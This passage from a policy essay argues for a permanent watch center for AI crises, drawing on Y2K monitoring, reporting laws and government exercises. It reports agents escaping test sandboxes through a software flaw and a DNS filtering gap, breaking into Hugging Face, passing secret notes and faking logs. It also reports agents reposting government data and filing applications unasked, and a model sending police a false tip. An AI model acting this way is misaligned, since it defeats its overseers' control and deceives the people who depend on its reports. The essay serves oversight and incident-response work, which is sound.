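| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signers of the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, to regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
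| EU AI Act, Article 73, waiting on the postponed high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | As in Article 55 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority, which tells the Commission | Yes, to regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
| China's network incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Network operators | Incidents above a set severity, including software faults | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or provincial internet regulators | No channel for it |

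These triggers leave out the kind of failure Y2K officials feared most. Suppose an update to a popular AI model scrambles operating schedules at 300 hospitals in six countries. Staff notice within hours, postpone thousands of operations and go back to paper for two days, and nobody is seriously hurt. This would be an AI-driven crisis, meaning a disruption in which failure or misuse of AI harms services in several places at once.

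The developer would have nothing to report in California or New York, because the model made a mistake but didn't attack anyone or escape control. In the EU, the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible to be reportable, and the hospitals recovered in two days. European hospitals might still have to report under NIS 2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours. Those reports would go first to separate national offices, and a hospital might not know that the model was to blame.

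### A cyberattack below the threshold

The first big test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) used a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

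On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception trigger could plausibly have applied. It arguably did, because the agents falsified their logs in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not to bring out deception. But a developer must also judge that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that. An agency spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach linked to an AI developer.

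The details came from OpenAI and from outside researchers it chose to let in, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The researchers could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents had taken over a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, and the public learned about it from journalists about four months later.

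Companies can take an incident seriously without having to report it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while a separate Preparedness Framework guides the company's own decisions and may define catastrophic risk differently. By late August OpenAI wanted a tougher law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations, not yet law, to expand incident reporting and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, had also concluded that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

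### Voluntary reporting

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tried to make reports comparable, so that a regulator in Canada could read a Japanese report without guessing what the categories meant. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 things to record about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the form. The form is more detailed than Global Status Watch's color codes, but it sets no deadline and no government has to use it.

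The OECD also runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news stories around the world. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, takes submissions from the public and links them to press coverage. Both can easily track incidents across borders, and anyone can read them. But they are mostly limited to what journalists have reported, so the German website could not have appeared as an OpenAI incident until reporters made the connection.

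Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, founded a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes have run joint exercises to compare how they test models, which helps them agree on what a model can do. They have no duty to alert each other when a model does something dangerous, so the network looks more like the conferences held before Y2K than the conference calls held during the rollover.

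The US government has focused on getting early access to models. Under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, companies can give it access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI said it would take part, according to *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the review as voluntary and said its details were unpublished. Early access could warn officials about a dangerous model before the public gets it, but it is much less useful for accidents during training, which can happen long before a release date is set.

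The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a center to share information about AI threats among critical industries, according to Mintz's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that American states share reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

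### OpenAI's halt, 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent doing a search task in training was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and got through to a public chatbot.

| Date | What happened | Who found out |
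|---|---|---|
| 20 September | A monitoring system raises an alarm within 15 minutes; reviewers get it 3 minutes later | OpenAI staff |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it is reviewing incidents from the summer on federal websites, and hours later announces the pause | The public |
| 26 to 29 September | News reports in the United States, India and China | Readers abroad |
| 1 October | The pause ends | |

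OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the whole pause from 20 September, but Condon's Associated Press story, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), puts the decision to halt on 25 September. If Condon is right, other runs may have continued for up to five days after the escape.

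The public learned of the incident because OpenAI published a document. Some officials may have known earlier, but outsiders can't tell because a report to California would have been confidential. Condon describes only one direct warning to government, in which OpenAI told federal agencies about separate summer incidents where its agents had searched their websites. At the Department of Education, the agents found developer keys for government data but collected only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

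OpenAI probably had no duty in California to report the September escape, since nobody was hurt and the agent had not clearly deceived anyone. Even if it had, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, four days after training restarted. If New York's law had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 September or a little later, depending on when OpenAI worked out what had happened. OpenAI's own deadlines are much shorter. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), on an earlier pause, reported that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, or they must stop the run.

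Chinese readers got the news from state television and newspapers. 北京商报 also traced a rumor that AI had secretly planted self-copying instructions across the internet to an American television interview, in which former presidential candidate Andrew Yang had passed on the opinion of an unnamed laboratory head. OpenAI had not confirmed the rumor. The company had published research on such instructions on 25 September, but the experiments took place in simulations and it had seen no effects outside them. In 1999 the ICC would have sent such a rumor to a federal agency to check, whereas this time a newspaper compared it with a company's research paper.

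That same week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Condon's story does not mention a channel for this. Trump played down the risks soon afterwards.

### Nobody has the live picture

No public body now monitors AI failures across borders in real time. A developer's staff can see a failure as it happens, but only in their own company's models. Governments get reports afterwards, if the incident qualifies. The OECD's monitor covers the most countries, but it can't report a failure before the press does. Among regulators, the EU's AI Office comes closest to real-time, cross-border monitoring, because any developer that sells a powerful model in Europe must report to it, wherever the developer is based. Those reports can still take up to 15 days, and it is less clear that the duty covers unreleased models, like most of those that attacked Hugging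 Face.

The gap would matter most if several developers' models failed in the same way at once. Two developers might find the same dangerous behavior in their models in the same week, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. One might report it to California and the other to the EU's AI Office. Both reports would be confidential. California's law gives its officials no explicit power to share reports with Europe, and the AI Office would need a confidentiality agreement before it could share its own. Unless the two companies talked to each other, each office would know of only one incident.

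## What a permanent watch center for AI crises would need

The Y2K centers closed because the date they were watching for had passed. A center for AI-driven crises would have to be permanent, with staff on duty all year, and would lack most of what made the rollover easy to monitor.

The Y2K command centers' biggest advantage was that governments knew the date years ahead, so they could borrow officials for a week and then send them home. Nobody can predict the date of the next serious AI failure. The Y2K rollover also reached eastern countries first, which gave those further west some warning. An AI failure would give little, because a bad update to a model could reach customers in every time zone within minutes, as CrowdStrike's file did in 2024.

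Y2K was also easy to recognize. Bosch called it "a technical problem readily understood", and a clerk who opened a water bill dated 1900 could guess the cause. If an AI system started sending patients to the wrong operating rooms, nurses would see the same errors whether the cause was a new version of the model, an attacker's instructions, bad data from another program or a mistake in how the hospital set it up.

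Organizations also had less reason to hide problems in 1999 than they would in an AI crisis, though many companies still kept quiet. Nearly every organization had date faults, so admitting one was not shameful. A developer that reports its agent for breaking into another company admits that its own safeguards failed, and someone who uses AI to attack a power company will not report anything.

AI is easier to watch than the Y2K bug in one respect, because a few companies run the strongest models and can record what they do, whereas date fields were scattered through millions of programs. OpenAI's own monitoring caught the September escape. But this advantage disappears with open models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which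 such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it moved between devices.

A watch center might also fail at the same time as the services it watches. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) counted 1,179 AI-enabled products for American emergency managers. Many are probably built on models from the same few companies. If a center sorted incoming reports with the same model that hospitals used for scheduling, a bad update could disrupt the hospitals and make the center misfile their complaints. The center therefore needs a way to work a whole shift without AI, and its staff need to practice it.

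### What officials lacked in the exercises

In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments relied mostly on developers' own testing and monitoring. The researchers recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and possibly mandatory reporting.

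*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to decide how to respond to a crisis. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

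If the players blamed China, they thought the United States should prepare for a military move elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both. They also noted that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks, because it could see little of the AI's behavior directly.

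Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the exercises. In one run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The researchers were also looking for capabilities that the government lacked, so a long wish list was likely. The demand for attribution is more convincing than the rest of the list because it came up in all four runs and changed what the players decided.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation with more ambiguous evidence. In *Responding to the Unknown*, players in government roles received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference.

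*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 per session, played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the ministers' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival released an equally capable open model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost the influence they had over the first developer. Without agreed thresholds, they spent their time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, which might have been biased.

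In the first hour, a crisis meeting needs to know who or what is responsible, how bad the crisis is, and whether the developer's account is true. But in the American runs, an expert briefed the players at the start of each half, so nobody had to collect reports from dozens of companies, some of them late and some wrong. Collecting such reports is most of a watch center's work, and the evidence on how to do it comes from Y2K.

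### Reports that staff can compare

The Y2K centers gained a lot from fixed questions that everyone answered in the same format. But the ICC's form had no field for the make of equipment, so if twelve county pumps had failed because of the same controller, staff could easily have missed the connection. A form for AI failures should therefore have fields for the model and version. It should also have a field for how the failure affected the service, which outsiders rarely asked about with Y2K faults.

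American officials have started to define the terms. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that companies must report and remedy such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

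Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It also covers near misses. A watch center needs to distinguish ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, because this determines whether to call the victim's security team or the developer first.

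The form should also record when the incident happened, when the company noticed and when it told someone. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A form with a single date would not show that the company took about two months to notice the incident but only days to report it.

Positive reporting worked best in 1999 where someone had a complete list of who should report, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. A list of the largest AI developers would be much shorter, and each could send a short report every 12 hours. Hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on AI should report as well, because no developer would report on behalf of an open model.

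Status reports should also expire. On 4 January 2000, nearly half of the countries on Global Status Watch still showed status colors from the holiday, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On a new system, a green code could turn gray after 12 hours unless someone renewed it. Expiry would not have helped in Philadelphia, since Anthropic could truthfully have reported nothing wrong every day in August.

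### How bad is bad enough

The ICC's status colors were not based on numerical thresholds. California's law uses exact numbers, but they are so high that a serious failure can fall far below them. Several numerical thresholds, set at increasing levels of severity, would avoid both problems.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built such a scheme from rules in finance, public health and aviation and tried it on ten cases, most of them real. It sorts each incident into one of three outcomes: countries must coordinate, they should be alerted, or no international response is needed. Five cases went into the first group, two into the second and three into the third. The third group included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had included as a near miss.

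Two of their findings bear directly on a watch center:

- Incidents with the same root cause should count together. European financial firms already have to do this when their computers fail, under a regulation called DORA. The twelve broken pumps would then have been one large incident.
- For harm that never stops, the useful signal is an unusual change in its rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A center that raised an alarm at any such case would raise one permanently. It should do so if the share doubled in a month.

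In December 1999, Koskinen's council published how many cash machines are normally broken. Few comparable figures exist for AI failures, so the center would spend most of its first year measuring what is normal.

DORA also has usable numerical thresholds. It classifies incidents as major by measures such as affecting more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, touching at least two EU countries or costing over €100,000. No current AI law clearly covers the imaginary AI update that scrambled schedules at 300 hospitals, but it would pass DORA's thresholds for duration and spread after a day.

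*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5 specifically for loss of control. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At level 1, researchers have seen the indicators only in tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, the system hides what it is doing, or there is measurable harm.

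The scale would be hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents also broke into another company and hid some of what they did, which suggests level 4. Two careful officers could grade the same evidence three levels apart. The ICC had the same trouble with yellow and red. The remedy is probably for everyone to grade a set of worked cases together beforehand. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so an officer would have more than one scale to choose from.

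A threshold must also trigger escalation early enough for countries to contain the problem together, according to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a companion post to the stress test. For a few kinds of event, Gomez and colleagues would therefore require a report before anyone is hurt. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report a single case of smallpox.

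### Getting honest reports

A frank incident report can help other developers, but it can also help a plaintiff's lawyer, because it may set out what engineers knew and which safeguard failed. Congress addressed this problem in 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. The Y2K Act of July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought the laws had helped companies share information about repairs, but it found that companies still had no incentive to report failures.

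Legal protection is therefore necessary but probably not enough. In November 2026 the White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site. Protection from regulators would not stop private lawsuits. Companies also need something in return, and a center could offer reporting companies early access to everyone else's near misses. International aviation rules go further by requiring investigators to study near misses without assigning blame.

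Even people who report honestly make mistakes, so someone has to check their reports. Nobody checked the reports on Global Status Watch, which helps to explain why 32 countries had nothing to report. The best checks in 1999 came from customers. The Senate committee described telephone companies assessing the power industry, banks assessing the telephone companies, and power companies assessing both. Publishing reports on each other made it harder for any of these groups to look only at its own systems.

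For AI, the equivalent would be to compare a developer's reports with those of its customers and victims. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. GovAI also writes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A center would need the right to request an agent's logs and a few engineers of its own who can read them.

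### People to call and ways to reach them

The UN's directory of coordinators may have been the cheapest useful thing produced for Y2K. An AI watch center would need a similar list, with a duty officer on call day and night for each developer, large cloud company and critical service. The contacts that New York will require from large developers would be a start. Someone should call the numbers every month, because people change jobs.

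The center also needs a second way to communicate, as the ICC had. Players in one of RAND's four American exercises pointed out that a rogue AI agent might already have compromised ordinary telecommunications. They wanted a channel they could trust but did not work out what it would be. A voice line alone would not be enough. AI systems can now imitate voices, so callers would need a way to prove who they are. The false tip in Philadelphia shows that an AI model can also send false information to an official reporting channel without anyone telling it to.

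Rival governments would have to talk before a crisis. Players in all four American runs wanted a back channel to China for rogue AI agents, and wanted officials to be familiar with it in advance. In early October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was proposing a process for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong with AI, assuming Beijing agreed (The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026)). China would have officials to answer, since its government classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A Chinese standards committee also issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to the same paper.

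The history of missile warnings suggests starting small. The joint center planned for Moscow never opened, but simple launch notices have lasted. A notice about an AI crisis could have five fields: the kind of system, when the problem began, what it is affecting, whether it is still running, and whom to call. It would be harder to send than a launch notice because it would admit a failure and might reveal how advanced a secret model is.

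Finally, someone who receives a warning has to be able to act on it. Koskinen's rule that the ICC should leave decisions to others would suit an AI center too, but the list of people who can act is different. A developer can stop a model, a cloud company can cut off access to its computers, and a hospital can go back to paper. RAND's players wanted to shut down particular systems quickly but thought the government had little ability to do so, partly because the equipment might come from foreign manufacturers. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about responding to it. Before it needs to call anyone, the center should know who can switch off each system and how long that takes.

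Exercises would reveal gaps if they tested the center's technical systems as well as its decisions. The ICC never tested its software with all fifty states reporting at once. CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and international partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It would also be useful to hold an exercise in which every reporter files an urgent report within the same ten minutes while the center's own AI tools are switched off.

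### Two illustrative calculations

Both examples below use round assumptions to show the scale of the work.

If the 159 countries that took part in Global Status Watch reported on its eight sectors twice a day, as the ICC asked of its own reporters, a watch center would receive 159 × 8 × 2 = 2,544 reports a day. If 1 percent of them wrongly showed a problem, staff would have about 25 false alarms to check every day. If one report in 10,000 concerned a real failure, such a report would arrive about every four days. The table shows the results at different error rates, assuming each check takes half an hour.

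| Share of reports that are false alarms | False alarms a day | Staff time to check them | False alarms for each real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 or 3 | 1.3 hours | 10 |
| 1 percent | 25 | 13 hours | 100 |
| 5 percent | 127 | 64 hours | 500 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two people could do the checking in a day. At 5 percent, it would take eight people working full time. The harder problem is that even at 1 percent, 100 of every 101 alerts would be false, and by the third week the staff might check less carefully.

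Missing reports add to this. Each country would file its eight colors on one form, so the center would expect 318 forms a day, and if 5 percent were late, someone would have 16 calls to make. AI developers might produce more work than the countries. In September, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. If 20,000 of these reached the center over a year, it would get 55 a day. That is a strong reason to make developers group similar episodes before reporting them.

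Staffing the center around the clock would take about five people per seat. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each seat needs 4.2 people, plus cover for holidays, illness and training. With a seat for each of the ICC's 24 sectors and one for a shift leader, the center would need about 125 people. Longer shifts would mean fewer handovers but the same number of people. According to the National Communications System's *Y2K Bug Doesn’t Infect NS/EP Telecommunications*, its emergency team worked shifts of 8 to 12 hours at the rollover, but only for a few days.

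At an assumed $200,000 a person, salaries and overheads would cost $25 million a year. Three countries in different time zones could split the work, each covering its own daytime with about 42 people and paying a third of the cost. Nobody would work nights, but each country would depend completely on the other two for two-thirds of every day, which only close allies would accept.

### Objections

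Attention to a threat fades once it has passed. News On 6 reported that a year after the rollover, the Y2K teams had disbanded and their members had moved on. The best defense is to give the center daily work, as the telephone industry's coordinating center has had since 1984. AI would supply plenty, and staff who handled dozens of small incidents a week would stay in practice and know their contacts. But daily work would not protect the budget. Politicians may ask why they are paying for a crisis center that mostly deals with minor faults, and a quiet year would look like proof that they did not need it.

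Officials defended the ICC's price as an investment in monitoring later threats to computers, according to Government Executive, but the center closed before that investment could pay off. A permanent center at $25 million a year would cost about 1 percent of CISA's requested budget. That estimate leaves out the larger expense, the cost of reporting for every hospital, bank and developer required to do so. Nobody knows how large that expense would be, and it would grow as the center required more organizations to report.

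Cyber centers already do some of this, and a new body might only compete with them for staff, so it makes sense to put the AI desks inside an existing center. Attacks that use AI and failures of AI often look alike in the first hour, and CISA already has a watch floor, shifts and contacts. But CISA has far fewer staff than it did in early 2025. Its usual contacts are also the security teams of companies under attack, whereas in a control incident the person with the answers may be a researcher who runs training at an AI company. CISA would have to build relationships with those researchers from scratch.

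Companies will want to protect their secrets, but the nuclear regulators' early warning system shows that members will share minor faults on a closed network. The telephone companies could also report anonymously. A watch center could send its first alert without any trade secrets, as long as it knew which model was failing, where, and whether it had stopped. Later it would need details such as how an agent got past a safeguard. Other developers would need those details too, but attackers would want to steal them, so the center would become a target for spies.

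Some companies will worry more about the government than about spies. On paper, the best reassurance is a center that, like the ICC, could not give orders, and it would be stronger still if no regulator could use the reports as evidence. Washington currently offers little of this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the process for AI companies to report incidents, has vowed to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

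The White House called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A company facing vague duties and a strongly worded threat may well report as little as it can. Separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish would help, but a president could always order them to share the reports.

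False alarms might also frighten the public. It would help to publish ordinary failure rates beforehand, as Koskinen's council did. The European officials in RAND's exercises also found that specific, practical advice for the people most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. A center could keep its 25 daily false alarms private and publish only what it had confirmed, but fast-moving rumors would then spread before it responded. And if it stayed silent about a real failure while it checked, as the Pentagon did about its satellite station, people might not believe its next all-clear.
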